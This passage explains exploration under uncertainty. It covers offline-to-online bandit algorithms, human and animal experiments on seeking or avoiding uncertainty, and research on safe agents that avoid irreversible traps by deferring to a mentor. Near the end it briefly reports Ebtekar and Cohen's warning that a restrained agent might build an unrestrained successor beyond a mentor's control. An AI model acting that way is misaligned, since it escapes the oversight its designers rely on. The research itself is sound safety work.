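With one round, UCB and LCB have the same worst-case shortfall against the best option (1/√100), as they do in Xiao and colleagues' analysis of fixed data. They differ when compared with the old policy, because UCB may use its only round on a poorly known option and never use the result, while LCB picks an option the data support.

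At 10,000 rounds, the same as the number of trials in the dataset, UCB does better measured against the best option, and LCB does better measured against the old policy. UCB's regret against the best option is now of order √(KT), while LCB's is of order T/√100, because LCB may settle on an inferior option and never try the best one again. Against the old policy, LCB's loss per round is at most the sum of the square roots of the ten trial counts, divided by m, or about 0.019.

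Far beyond m, UCB does better by both standards. For this dataset, the two upper bounds on regret against the old policy cross at roughly 29,000 rounds. These bounds can be much higher than the actual regret, and an agent that finds something better than the old policy ends up with negative regret against it.

The case for starting out pessimistic depends on uneven data as well as a short horizon. If all ten options had 1,000 trials each, the two rules would tie with a horizon of one round, and UCB's limits would be at least as good on both standards at every longer horizon.

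### An exploration budget

Sentenac and colleagues' own algorithm, OTO (for "offline to online"), checks its exploration budget each round. If the budget is positive, it plays the option that UCB would choose. Otherwise it plays LCB's choice. In the signed rule, if the uncertainty is 1/√n and n counts both old and new trials, w switches between +√(log(K/δ)/2) and −√(log(K/δ)/2). With K = 20 options, T = 200 rounds and δ = 1/T², these values are about 2.6 and −2.6.

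The budget measures reward against a floor. To set the floor, OTO takes the lower end of LCB's first choice and subtracts a small allowance, αβ. Here β reflects how uncertain the data leave the old policy's average reward, and α is a setting that the user chooses. The budget adds up three things:

- for every past round of exploration, the current lower end of the option tried, minus the floor
- the lower end of the option UCB wants to try now, minus the floor
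- one allowance for each cautious round so far and for each round still to come after this one

Suppose LCB's first choice has a lower end of 0.50 and the allowance is 0.02, so the floor is 0.48. UCB's choice has a lower end of 0. With 200 rounds, the budget starts at −0.48 + 199 × 0.02 = 3.50. Each further trial that leaves the lower end at 0 reduces the budget by 0.50, so OTO explores for seven rounds and then switches to LCB's choice. With 2,000 rounds, the budget allows 79 such trials. If the trials raise the option's lower end above 0.48, all its earlier trials add to the budget instead of reducing it.

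OTO counts the allowances from future cautious rounds in advance, so it explores at the beginning, when the information will be useful for longest. If the horizon is unknown, OTO starts with an assumed horizon of two rounds and doubles it whenever it runs out. Each doubling adds to the budget and can lead to another burst of exploration.

The guarantee has one part for each standard. With a known horizon and a probability of at least 1 − 2Tδ:

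regret against old policy ≤ (1 + α)βT

regret against best option ≤ UCB-type regret + 12K log(K/δ)/(αβ)

With an unknown horizon, the first limit has 2α instead of α. The first line is close to LCB's limit, and the budget adds the last term in the second line. Raising α loosens the budget, which shrinks that term but weakens the protection against doing worse than the old policy. At α = 0 the budget is never positive and OTO is the same as LCB, while at high values it behaves like UCB. In the experiments, values from 0.1 to 1 worked best.

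The second limit on the agent's loss grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, but it can be large. For the dataset in the table, with α = 1 and δ = 1/T², it is about 25,000 over a million rounds, or 0.025 per round. Over 10,000 rounds it is about 21,000, which is more than the agent could lose, so this limit is useful only for long runs.

### How it performs

OTO does much better in simulations than this limit suggests. Sentenac and colleagues tested it on 20 options, ten with 200 recorded trials each and ten with none. The recorded options gave an average reward of 0.50. When every unrecorded option gave 0.25, LCB did best, and OTO explored briefly before switching to LCB for good. When one unrecorded option gave 0.75, LCB still beat UCB over 200 rounds, because UCB hadn't finished exploring. Over 2,000 rounds UCB did far better, and OTO followed it throughout. In that last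 case, OTO did somewhat worse when it wasn't given the horizon, because it switched to cautious choices several times.

They also used real click records to simulate a company choosing among models that predict which advertisements people will click. One model had already been in service and had selected the advertisements in the dataset. In one setting where a new model was better than the existing one, LCB earned more over 3,000 rounds and UCB earned more over 300,000. With α at 0.3 or 1, OTO came close to the better of the two over both periods.

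Picking the model with the lowest prediction error on the company's records did worse than the bandit methods in every case. The records were misleading because they covered only advertisements that the old model had rated highly. On those records, the old model had an error of 0.666 and the model that looked best had an error of 0.566. On a representative sample, their errors were 0.394 and 0.640. Neither an agent with w at zero nor one with a penalty based only on the number of records would have had any protection against this kind of mistake.

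The proofs for OTO cover only bandits with a finite set of separate options. *Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Bandits* (Chandak, Kitamura and Tan, 2026) extends the approach to options described by shared features, where trying one option also provides information about others. The regret depends mainly on the number of features, which helps when options far outnumber features. In simulations with 100 options and 20 features, the agent stayed close to the pessimist over 1,000 rounds and came to resemble the optimist over 8,000.

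Their budget counts only what the agent has already saved, so the agent plays safe first and explores later. This protects it if someone stops the run early, whereas OTO may by then have spent savings it has not yet made. But in the break-even example with seven rounds, trying the unknown option immediately gains 0.03 on average, and waiting one round to save first removes that gain.

Chandak and colleagues leave open what happens when conditions change between the dataset and deployment, or when rewards depend nonlinearly on the features. Neither guarantee covers tasks in which an action changes the agent's later options. In those tasks, a single exploratory step could lose more than one round's reward, and a budget that counts losses one round at a time would underestimate the loss.

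## How people switch between seeking and avoiding uncertainty

Psychologists can estimate a person's novelty weight, w, from how much pay the person gives up to try a poorly known option, or how much extra pay they want to try it. In several experiments, the same people did both, depending on how much time was left or how much they already knew.

### The horizon task

The usual test of whether people take the remaining time into account is the horizon task, which Robert Wilson and colleagues introduced in *Humans use directed and random exploration to solve the explore-exploit dilemma* (2014). Princeton students each played 320 short games with two slot machines. Each machine's payouts varied around a fixed average with a standard deviation of 8 points. The experimenters dictated the first four plays, which were either two on each machine or one on one machine and three on the other. The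 student then made either one or six free choices, and knew from the start of the game how many there would be.

The dictated plays make it possible to tell whether people avoid a machine because it is unfamiliar or because it has paid less. When people choose freely, they play the better machine more often, so the less familiar machine is usually also the one that has paid less. Wilson's team therefore analyzed only the first free choice. Games with a single free choice serve as a baseline because people can't use what they learn from that choice. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* explains that comparing against this baseline removes each person's general like or dislike of unknown odds.

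With six choices left, the students picked the machine they had seen once about half the time when its average was 8 points lower than that of the machine they had seen three times. If uncertainty is 8/√n points, where n is the number of times a machine has been seen, it is 8.0 points for the first machine and 4.6 for the second. The weight on uncertainty, w, then has to be about 2.4 to offset the 8-point gap in averages. For 25 of the 30 students in the analysis, the uncertainty bonus was larger with six choices left than with one.

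So people adjust w in the direction implied by the calculation of when a trial is worthwhile, but not by the right amount. Their bonus was larger than an ideal player's. They also chose more randomly when they had six choices, which an ideal player would never do.

### When the estimate does the work

*Strategies for exploration in the domain of losses* (Krueger, Wilson and Cohen, 2017) added a condition to the task in which the machines took points away and people tried to lose as few as possible. The 34 people in the analysis explored more when they had six choices to make than when they had one, and the increase was about the same in both conditions. When they were losing points, their choices also shifted toward the less familiar machine in both short and long games, though the evidence for this overall shift was modest (p = 0.046 on a one-sided test).

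It looks like a change in taste, and prospect theory, a well-known psychological account of risky choice, would explain it that way: people dislike uncertainty about gains and like it about losses. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in what people expect before they start. Suppose someone expects a machine to pay 30 points, or to take 30 in the losing games, and trusts this expectation as much as one observed play. Bayes' rule then gives these estimates:

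| Average so far | Estimate after one play | Estimate after three plays |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 45 | 52.5 |
| 40 | 35 | 37.5 |
| −40 | −35 | −37.5 |
| −60 | −45 | −52.5 |

The familiar machine looks better with gains and the unfamiliar one with losses, even though w is zero throughout. The gap is wider for amounts of 60 than for amounts of 40, whereas prospect theory predicts a weaker effect for larger amounts. The choices fitted the Bayesian account, more clearly for losses than for gains.

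Smith and Winkler proposed this same correction for the optimizer's curse. It makes w harder to measure in people, because a person who avoids an unfamiliar option may dislike uncertainty or may expect unfamiliar options to be worse than the experimenter's model assumes.

### From seeking to avoiding in one sitting

Trudel, Wittmann and Rushworth (2020) found that w changed sign within a single task. Their 24 participants had to locate a hidden target on a circle using estimates from "predictors". Each block had four predictors, two fairly accurate and two poor. On each trial, participants chose between two predictors, saw the chosen one's estimate and marked an interval around it. They earned points if the target fell inside the interval, and more points if the interval was narrower. A block lasted 15, 30 or 45 trials, and a bar on the screen showed how many remained.

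The first 15 trials followed the same pattern in all three kinds of block, so only the time left differed. During those trials in the two longer kinds, participants favored predictors they were uncertain about, but they avoided such predictors in the second half of blocks. The early preference was weaker than the later avoidance, and it fell just short of significance when the researchers pooled the first halves of all blocks (p = 0.057). Over the whole experiment the two tendencies largely cancelled out, so an analysis that ignored time would have found no reliable effect of uncertainty.

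A shrinking horizon can reduce w to zero but not below it, so something else, perhaps the payment scheme, must explain why participants avoided uncertainty near the end. Participants marked wider intervals when they were unsure how good a predictor was, and wider intervals earned fewer points. Uncertainty therefore reduced their points immediately in this task, so avoiding it near the end may have been sensible.

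Participants did the task in a brain scanner. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region that often tracks how much better the chosen option is than the rejected one, responded to uncertainty in opposite ways depending on the choice. When people chose the more uncertain and less accurate predictor, activity rose with its uncertainty relative to the other predictor's. When they chose the more accurate and more certain one, activity fell as its relative uncertainty rose. This reversal remained after Trudel and colleagues accounted for the possibility that the region merely responds to big differences of either kind. The scans show that the signal accompanies the switch in behavior, but not whether it causes the switch.

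### Novelty keeps its pull

In a simpler gambling task, people come to avoid uncertain options even when the expected payoff is the same. Cockburn, Man and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and uncertainty interact to regulate the balance between exploration and exploitation*, had 32 people visit 20 imaginary casinos and make about 20 choices in each between slot machines that paid a dollar or nothing. Each casino had three machines that the participant had seen in earlier casinos and two new ones, and the odds were set separately for each casino. A familiar machine could therefore have unknown odds, which let the researchers separate novelty from uncertainty.

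When two machines had about the same expected payoff, participants preferred a new one to a familiar one. Between two familiar machines, they preferred the one whose odds they knew better. At the start of their time in a casino, about half the participants sought uncertainty and half avoided it. Avoidance grew as the end approached, but new machines also became more attractive, even though there was less time to benefit from finding a good one. A second group of 79 people in Toronto also sought novelty and avoided uncertainty. Nussenbaum and colleagues' coin-hunting experiment, described at the start, supports the same conclusion, though the two teams share members.

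Cockburn and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which novelty and uncertainty affect choices in different ways. The weight on uncertainty depends on the time left. Novelty raises the starting estimate, as if the person had already seen the new machine win a few times, and makes the person less sensitive to the machine's uncertainty. An earlier brain-imaging study, *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans*, also found that a model with higher starting values for new items best described people's choices.

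Suppose a person credits a new machine with two imaginary wins, and otherwise starts from an even chance with the weight of two plays. The person then estimates a 75% chance of winning on the new machine, and 50% on a familiar machine in a new casino. After ten plays and five wins on each machine, the estimates are 57% and 50%. The new machine's head start shrinks as the person plays it but doesn't depend on how much time is left, so a machine that first appears near the end still gets the full benefit.

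Seeking novelty takes little computation, but it can waste a lot of time. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave people a task with many steps in which they searched for money. The participants explored too much, and novel parts of the environment distracted them even when exploring didn't help. In the researchers' model, the influence of novelty relative to money depends on how optimistic people are about finding a larger reward.

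### When everything is uncertain

Time and money can't explain every switch. In *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty*, Abir, Shadlen and Shohamy showed 194 participants four tables, each with two decks of cards in two colors, and asked them to learn which deck on each table had more of a given color. On each trial, participants chose one of two tables and turned over a card there. After at least ten trials, a test came at a random moment and paid 25 cents for each correct answer. Turning over cards paid nothing, so the only reason to prefer one table was to learn.

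Most of the time, participants chose the table they knew less about. But when they knew very little about both tables, they chose the one they knew more about. The researchers measured uncertainty in nats, a unit of entropy equal to about 1.44 bits. Someone with no idea which deck has more orange cards has 0.69 nats of uncertainty about that table, or 1.39 nats for two tables. Participants switched when their total uncertainty passed 1.28 nats, which corresponds to being about 66% sure of the answer for each table. About 22% of trials were above this threshold.

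Abir and colleagues attribute the switch to mental effort. To choose by uncertainty, a person has to recall what they have seen at each table and compare how much is still unknown, which is hard when they have little to go on. Several findings support parts of this account:

- Participants took longer to decide when the two tables were close in uncertainty, and those who deliberated longer did better on the tests. Good exploration apparently takes work.
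- They tended to return to the table they had chosen last, and these choices were quicker and depended less on uncertainty. People who repeated themselves more also avoided uncertainty more when both tables were poorly known.
- When they hadn't visited either table for a long time, their choices became more random. Forgetting therefore looked different from the switch, which had a consistent direction.

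The evidence is indirect. The researchers couldn't test whether avoidance itself saved time, because people avoided uncertainty on the hardest trials. They don't know which mental step is the demanding one, or how avoidance makes it easier. Other experiments link total uncertainty to a different response. In *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies*, Tomov, Truong and colleagues (2020) scanned 31 people and found that the difference in uncertainty between options guided which ones they explored, while total uncertainty made their exploration more random.

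The researchers also conclude that avoidance did not impair learning, but among participants who sought uncertainty equally below the threshold, those who avoided it more above the threshold scored worse on the tests. Participants who avoided uncertainty more did score better overall, but they also tended to seek it more below the threshold.

Some of the avoidance may not reduce how much people learn, though. Suppose every proportion of colors in a deck is equally likely. The first card from an untouched table then reduces uncertainty about how its two decks compare by 0.057 nats on average. At a table where a person has seen one card, a card from the other deck reduces it by 0.065 nats. People can therefore learn more from the table they are less uncertain about, because comparing the decks takes cards from both.

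If effort is the explanation, the threshold reflects the limits of human memory. There would be no reason to build the same switch into a program that stores an exact tally for every deck, because it can compare uncertainties with almost no computation. The switch might be useful in a program that lacks the computing power to make the comparison.

### Differences between people and between species

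People differ widely in how they respond to uncertainty. Paunov and colleagues, in *Multiple and subject-specific roles of uncertainty in reward-guided decision-making*, analyzed 56 people who made long series of choices between two options whose payoffs changed without warning. On average, people slightly avoided uncertainty, but some consistently sought it and others consistently avoided it. A person's tendency in one session predicted their tendency on another day moderately well (a correlation of 0.49). People who felt more anxious tended to avoid uncertainty more (a correlation of −0.32 between anxiety and uncertainty seeking).

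Two habits complicate such measurements. Participants tended to repeat their last choice, and they tended to stay after a pleasant surprise and switch after a disappointment. Someone who leaves a familiar option after a bad payoff may seem to be seeking uncertainty when they are only reacting to the payoff. Leaving these habits out of the analysis made the effect of uncertainty look larger. Participants also relied on these habits more when they were uncertain about both options, which resembles the pattern with the card tables.

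In its assessment of Paunov and colleagues' paper, the journal eLife called the evidence solid but asked for the claims about stability and mental health to be refined. The link with anxiety is particularly doubtful, because *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality* reports no connection between exploration and either personality or psychiatric measures.

People may also differ in how much they use what they learn. Nussenbaum (2024) found signs in 163 adults that a person's sensitivity to the value of information may reflect how much they use information in later choices. A longer horizon adds little to the value of information for someone who won't use it.

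Economists call known odds risk and unknown odds ambiguity, and people often give up expected reward to avoid ambiguity. Hayden (2010) reports that four rhesus monkeys, choosing between gambles for juice, also preferred known odds to hidden ones, even when this meant getting less juice. This suggests that ambiguity aversion doesn't require language or the fear of embarrassment, which are often used to explain it in people.

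The horizon affected rats differently from people in *The effects of time horizon and guided choices on explore-exploit decisions*, by Wang, Gerken and colleagues. In the rats' version of the horizon task, lights guided a rat to one of two feeders. Each feeder gave a fixed number of drops of sugar water throughout a game. The rat then chose freely between that feeder and the unknown one, either once or six times. In a similar computer game, 40 students tried the unknown option more often when they had more choices to come, whereas the rats tried it less often. The difference in the rats was unclear in a first experiment with six animals, but it was significant in a second with four, where each rat played both lengths of game on the same day.

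Rats may explore more in short games because the world seems more changeable and so needs more checking. They also explored more when the feeders gave random amounts, but their choices became noisier, which didn't happen in short games. Wang and colleagues therefore doubt that this is the whole explanation. After trying a worse option, students went straight back to the better one, while rats took several trials. Being slow to use what they found would make exploring less valuable to rats, but it wouldn't explain why they explored less in longer games.

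An engineer who wanted to copy nature would therefore have to choose between the students and the rats, and then among the students. The stakes in these experiments were also low. A participant who chose badly lost a dollar, some points or a few drops of sugar water, and the next game started afresh. No participant had to consider an option that could have ended all later games.

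## Irreversible harm and asking for help

The break-even example assumed that a bad trial costs the agent one round's reward. Now suppose that the unknown option might be a trap, a state from which the agent cannot recover the reward it could have had. The known option still pays 0.6 a round, and the unknown one still pays 0.9 every round with probability 0.1. But with probability q, the unknown option pays 0 from then on, whatever the agent does next. Otherwise it pays 0.4, and the agent can go back. With T rounds in total:

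average gain from trying = −0.15 − 0.4q + (T − 1) × (0.03 − 0.6q)

The first two terms are the loss in the first round. In each later round, the agent gains 0.3 with probability 0.1 and loses 0.6 with probability q.

| Chance of a trap, q | Gain over 10 rounds | Gain over 100 rounds | Gain over 1,000 rounds | Matching w, no limit on rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 2.82 | 29.82 | 3.00 |
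| 0.02 | 0.004 | 1.62 | 17.82 | 2.00 |
| 0.05 | −0.17 | −0.17 | −0.17 | 1.00 |
| 0.10 | −0.46 | −3.16 | −30.16 | 0 |
| 0.20 | −1.04 | −9.14 | −90.14 | −0.53 |

With a 2% chance of a trap, trying becomes worthwhile at 10 rounds instead of 7. With a 5% chance, it never does, because the expected gains and losses cancel in every later round, leaving only the first-round loss. More rounds give the agent more time to use what it learns, but they also increase what it would lose to a trap, so above 5% they make the trial worse.

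The last column gives the novelty weight that leads to the right choice when the agent's estimate (0.45) and uncertainty (0.15) leave out the trap. The weight falls as the danger grows and is negative when q is above 0.10. If the estimate included the trap, it would be 0.37 at q = 0.20, and the right weight would be zero.

### The value of keeping a choice open

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied a similar problem, whether to develop a natural area when nobody can undo the development and its benefits are uncertain. Suppose a dam is worth 10, and the valley it would flood is worth either 4 or 14, with equal odds. The valley is worth 9 on average, so building the dam now looks better. But if the owner will learn the valley's worth next year, waiting lets them keep the valley if it is worth 14 and build the dam if it is worth 4. That is worth 12 on average, so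 the owner should wait unless the delay costs more than 2.

Economists use the term "option value" for the value of keeping a choice open. It counts against an irreversible action even for someone who cares only about the average outcome.

The owner of the valley learns by waiting, but the agent in the break-even example learns about the unknown option only by trying it. If the agent keeps its choice open forever, it never benefits from having that choice. Waiting helps the agent only if it has some way to learn about the option without taking it.

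### Why an agent can't try everything

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) reduces the difficulty to a single choice, the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result. Because both actions are equally novel, neither rewarding nor penalizing novelty helps the agent choose.

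Many guarantees, including UCBVI's, rule this problem out by assuming that the agent can be reset or can recover from its mistakes. Another approach judges the agent only by how well it does from its current position. By that standard, an agent that has entered Hell is behaving optimally, because nothing it could do there would be better.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, show that even this forgiving standard can be dangerous. They study agents that are asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, meaning any world whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. Such an agent's expected future reward gets arbitrarily close to the best achievable from wherever it is. They prove that, under one assumption, the agent will be either destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1.

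Here, "incapacitated" means that after some point the agent never again has a recognizable opportunity to cause its own destruction with more than a negligible probability. Cohen and colleagues regard this as a severe loss of ability for an agent in the real world. For example, an autopilot that had no way to crash a plane would presumably be unable to fly it.

The assumption is that the true world contains no "heaven", a course of action that brings almost the maximum reward forever. The agent can still get the maximum reward now and then.

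The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent has pressed a button three times and never presses it again. Everything it has seen is consistent with a second world in which the fourth press brings the maximum reward forever. That world is computable, so the agent has to become optimal there too. But without a fourth press, it will have the same experiences in both worlds, and its reward will stay below the maximum it could have had in the second world. This contradicts the guarantee, so the agent has to press a fourth time, and the same argument then applies to the fifth press.

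The argument also covers longer sequences of actions. In any recognizable kind of situation that keeps recurring, the agent has to try each sequence infinitely often. If a sequence has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving 500 attempts is about 0.7%, and that chance approaches zero as the attempts continue.

The theorem gives no date for the disaster, which could be far beyond any period people care about. Its conclusion is also less dramatic for simple systems, because "incapacitated" is defined broadly enough to include a chess program that can't destroy itself, even though the program has lost nothing. Most importantly, the theorem applies only to agents that have to become optimal in every computable world, so it doesn't cover an agent that may dismiss a far-fetched heaven and therefore doesn't have to keep testing for it.

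A Bayes-adaptive agent, which plans for what it might learn, can give up on an action that might be better. In an example by Cohen and colleagues, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another action gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 after that, or it always gives 0. At first, the chance that the second action will ever give 1 is one half, and trying it is worthwhile. If it still gives 0 at step 100, that chance has fallen to 1 in 103. The agent should then stop trying it, even though it may be missing out on twice the reward for the rest of its life.

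An agent in a world with traps has to leave some questions unanswered. Cohen and colleagues recall that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and it bothered him that he could never find out. They compare the agent's problem to raising children. Parents try to keep a child's mistakes recoverable until the child knows enough to judge which risks are too great.

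### Planning for the worst plausible world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that gives up the guarantee of finding the best policy to get a guarantee against new kinds of failure. The agent starts with many world-models and a degree of belief in each, which it updates by Bayes' rule. At every step, it takes the most probable models in order until together they account for more than a fraction β of its belief. It then picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models.

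Suppose the agent assigns 97% probability to a model in which a new action gives a reward of 0.9 every round, and 3% to a model in which the action is a trap that gives 0 forever. A familiar action gives 0.6 in both. With β = 0.95, the agent considers only the first model and takes the new action. With β = 0.98, it considers both and stays with the familiar one. If its beliefs are accurate, it then receives about 0.27 less reward per round, on average, than if it had taken the new action. Raising β has much the same effect as making a negative w more negative.

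An agent like this hardly explores. In the break-even example, the unknown option pays 0.4 in the most probable model, so the agent would refuse to try it at any β, even if it couldn't be a trap. Cohen and Hutter therefore give the agent a mentor, who can choose an action for it. The mentor may be a person or a policy already known to be safe.

To decide whether to hand over control to the mentor, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs and works out how well that mentor would do in that world. If the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor acts. The mentor also acts if the worst-case value of every policy is 0. In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and its chance of handing over control goes to zero.

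The safety guarantee covers events that have never happened, and nobody has to list them in advance. Take any event E that a program can check for within certain limits on time and memory. The agent's collection then includes a model that matches the real world exactly until E happens and gives zero reward forever after. No observation can count against this model relative to the true one until E occurs, because up to then the two make the same predictions. If β is high enough, the model stays in the set that the agent considers, and any action that would cause E has a worst-case value of 0. So the agent does something else or hands over to the mentor. The probability that it never causes E before the mentor does is at least:

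1 − (1 − β)/b

Here b is the agent's initial belief in the model where E ends all reward. If b is one in a million and the designers want 99% assurance, β has to be 0.99999999. The designers would have trouble choosing β, because b depends on what the true world is like and on an event they may never have thought of.

Even a highly pessimistic agent can outperform its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 0.5. The agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time, at any setting of β. But a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never take an action that the mentor would never take, as long as a program can check for such actions within the limits. This protects against new disasters, but the agent also misses some good actions that the mentor would never take.

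Cohen and Hutter's agent is a mathematical ideal that no one could run with a rich collection of models. They also mention 2003 experiments by Gaskett in which planning for the worst possible outcome did more harm than good.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) gets a similar result with a later, simpler design. The agent maximizes its average reward over all its models, but it is built to believe that rewards could fall as low as −L, when they actually lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of good rewards, it therefore has much more to lose than to gain from a change.

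Suppose L is 99 and the agent assigns a 2% probability to its situation leading to −99 forever. The value is then at most 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 99 = −1, and a mentor takes over at −1 or below. Right after something unprecedented, an agent with a wide enough range of beliefs always assigns some probability to such a disaster, because nothing in its past rules one out.

In this design, a moment is novel if a short program reading through the agent's history could stop at exactly that moment. "Stop the first time the agent opens a valve" is short, so the first valve opening is very novel. The ten-thousandth is much less novel because the program must also specify which opening to stop at. Ebtekar and Cohen proved that the agent, when acting for itself, never causes an event before a mentor does if L is at least 2^(K + C), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes the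 event and C is a constant. If that program is 20 bits longer, the threshold for L is about a million times larger. Their upper limit on the number of safety handovers grows in proportion to L, so wider protection may require much more of the mentor's time.

The mentor also takes over at random so that the agent can learn from it. These periods become rarer very slowly. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the schedule used in the proof, the mentor would still act about 70% of the time around the millionth step and about 4% around the trillionth.

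Nobody can compute the ideal agent exactly. It also treats good and bad events alike if they have never happened before, so it can't reach a result that a short program can recognize but that takes more skill than its mentors have. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that the agent might build a successor without the same restraints, and that a mentor who then took control of the original might be unable to stop the successor.

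### What a mentor's answer is worth

An agent that can ask for help doesn't have to choose between approaching the unknown and avoiding it. Suppose a mentor can reveal the unknown option's reward before the agent tries it. The agent then takes the option only if the reward is 0.9. Over 100 rounds, its total reward is on average 3.00 higher than if it always took the known option, however likely the trap is.

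Without a trap, the agent could have gained 2.82 by trying the option itself, so the mentor's answer adds only 0.18. If the chance of a trap is 5%, trying the option is a losing choice and the answer adds the full 3.00. Even a mentor who knows only whether the option is a trap adds 2.83. Asking is valuable in this example mostly because the agent can't undo a mistake.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn from watching the mentor act, the more likely it is to defer. What it can learn includes both how the world works and how the mentor behaves. For a stretch of m steps, it calculates:

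min(1, η × expected information gain/m)

The constant η sets how readily Mentee asks for help. For each length m, Mentee averages this quantity over the m-step stretches that begin now or began up to m − 1 steps ago, which makes it more likely to let the mentor finish a long demonstration. It then adds the averages for all lengths, weighted by 1/2 for one step, 1/6 for two, 1/12 for three and so on. The total is its probability of deferring to the mentor. When it doesn't defer, it maximizes expected reward under its current beliefs.

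So novelty still carries a bonus, but for asking the mentor rather than for taking the unfamiliar action. The bonus also runs out, because Mentee starts with a finite amount to learn. If its chance of deferring stayed above some fixed level, it would eventually learn an infinite amount. Cohen and colleagues proved that the chance of deferring goes to zero and that Mentee ends up doing at least as well as its mentor. Their proof puts no limit on how long this takes.

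The experiment placed Mentee in a grid of 100 cells containing walls, reward dispensers and traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee did better on average than its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps. The mentor's perfect knowledge of the traps made this an easy test of safety, but the results show that a mentor doesn't have to be good at the task.

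Mentee's guarantee covers only its exploration, which is as safe as its mentor. When Mentee acts for itself, it may generalize badly and fall into a trap it didn't predict. It has no protection against this, while the pessimistic agent has some.

### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) takes a different approach that does not require beliefs about whole worlds. The payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent tries to maximize the product of these probabilities. The product matters because small risks add up. An agent with a 99.9% chance of surviving each round has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000. The agent never sees the payoffs and learns only from what a mentor does when asked for help.

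They first proved that asking is not enough in general. If the agent asks in a shrinking share of rounds, there are problems where it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor never would. To build such a problem, they divided the possible situations into many sections and chose the safe action in each section independently, so the agent learns nothing about one section from an answer about another.

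Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million rounds, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. At least 90% of the sections get no question, so the agent guesses there and is wrong about 450,000 times. In this construction, a wrong guess may carry an average risk of catastrophe as small as 1 in 40,000, but the agent's chance of avoiding it over all the rounds is still only about 0.001%.

The agent can succeed if the mentor's behavior follows a pattern that it could learn in an ordinary task without catastrophes. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm has two parts:

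- A standard learning method predicts what the mentor would do. This limits how often the agent is wrong.
- Before following a prediction, the agent looks for the most similar past situation in which it asked for help and the mentor took the predicted action. If even that one is too different, it asks again. This limits how dangerous any single mistake can be.

The second part relies on an assumption called local generalization. If the mentor's action was safe in one situation, taking it in a similar situation must be nearly as safe as what the mentor would do there, and the maximum difference in safety must be proportional to the distance between the situations. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray, which usually carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumped between those sizes, the two spots would have to count as far apart under the measure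 of similarity.

Under these assumptions, the agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of rounds in which it asks for help both go to zero as the number of rounds grows. Plaut and colleagues (2025) extend the result to tasks in which actions change what happens later, with no resets and an unlimited number of states. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place, so an agent that enters Hell while the mentor reaches Heaven gets no credit for acting as well as it can in Hell. If R is the limit on the agent's total extra risk over T steps, its regret is at most (T + 1)R. Since R goes to zero as T grows, so does the average regret per step.

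The speed depends heavily on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the limits on both regret and questions are:

T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2))

Dividing by T gives the share of steps in which the agent may have to ask:

| Dimensions n | Share of questions over a million steps | Steps before the share falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10^4 |
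| 2 | 10% | 10^6 |
| 10 | 53% | 10^22 |
| 100 | 93% | 10^202 |

The mentor has to cover the whole range of situations with examples, and the number needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If ten examples cover a line well enough, a square needs a hundred and a ten-dimensional space needs ten billion. These are upper limits, and an agent whose situations stay within a small region would need to ask fewer questions. Plaut and colleagues suggest starting from a dataset of past decisions, which might greatly reduce the number.

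Their agent never uses the rewards, so it cannot learn that another action is better than the mentor's. Mentee and the pessimistic agent can outdo their mentors, but they have to maintain beliefs about entire worlds, which is impractical for anything complicated.

### Can the mentor be relied on?

These guarantees are all relative to the mentor, so if the mentor is careless, the agent may learn to be nearly as careless. Plaut and colleagues (2024) suggest that if no one can act as a safe mentor for some high-stakes use of AI, it may be better to avoid that use.

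The mentor doesn't need to recognize every danger. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor may be very unlikely to carry out a complicated and disastrous series of actions, yet fail to recognize the danger when an agent begins one. This is a reason to have the mentor choose the action rather than have a supervisor watch the agent and intervene.

The mentor also has to cope with situations that the agent has created. A surgeon who operates safely alone may not be safe taking over halfway through a machine's operation. Ebtekar and Cohen note that each mentor inherits the actions of earlier policies, and that researchers still need to study how realistic it is to assume that the mentor will never cause a catastrophe.

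### Does asking work in practice?

The agent must also recognize when to ask for help. Plaut and colleagues' proofs assume that it can measure perfectly how much its situation differs from familiar ones, which no current method can do.

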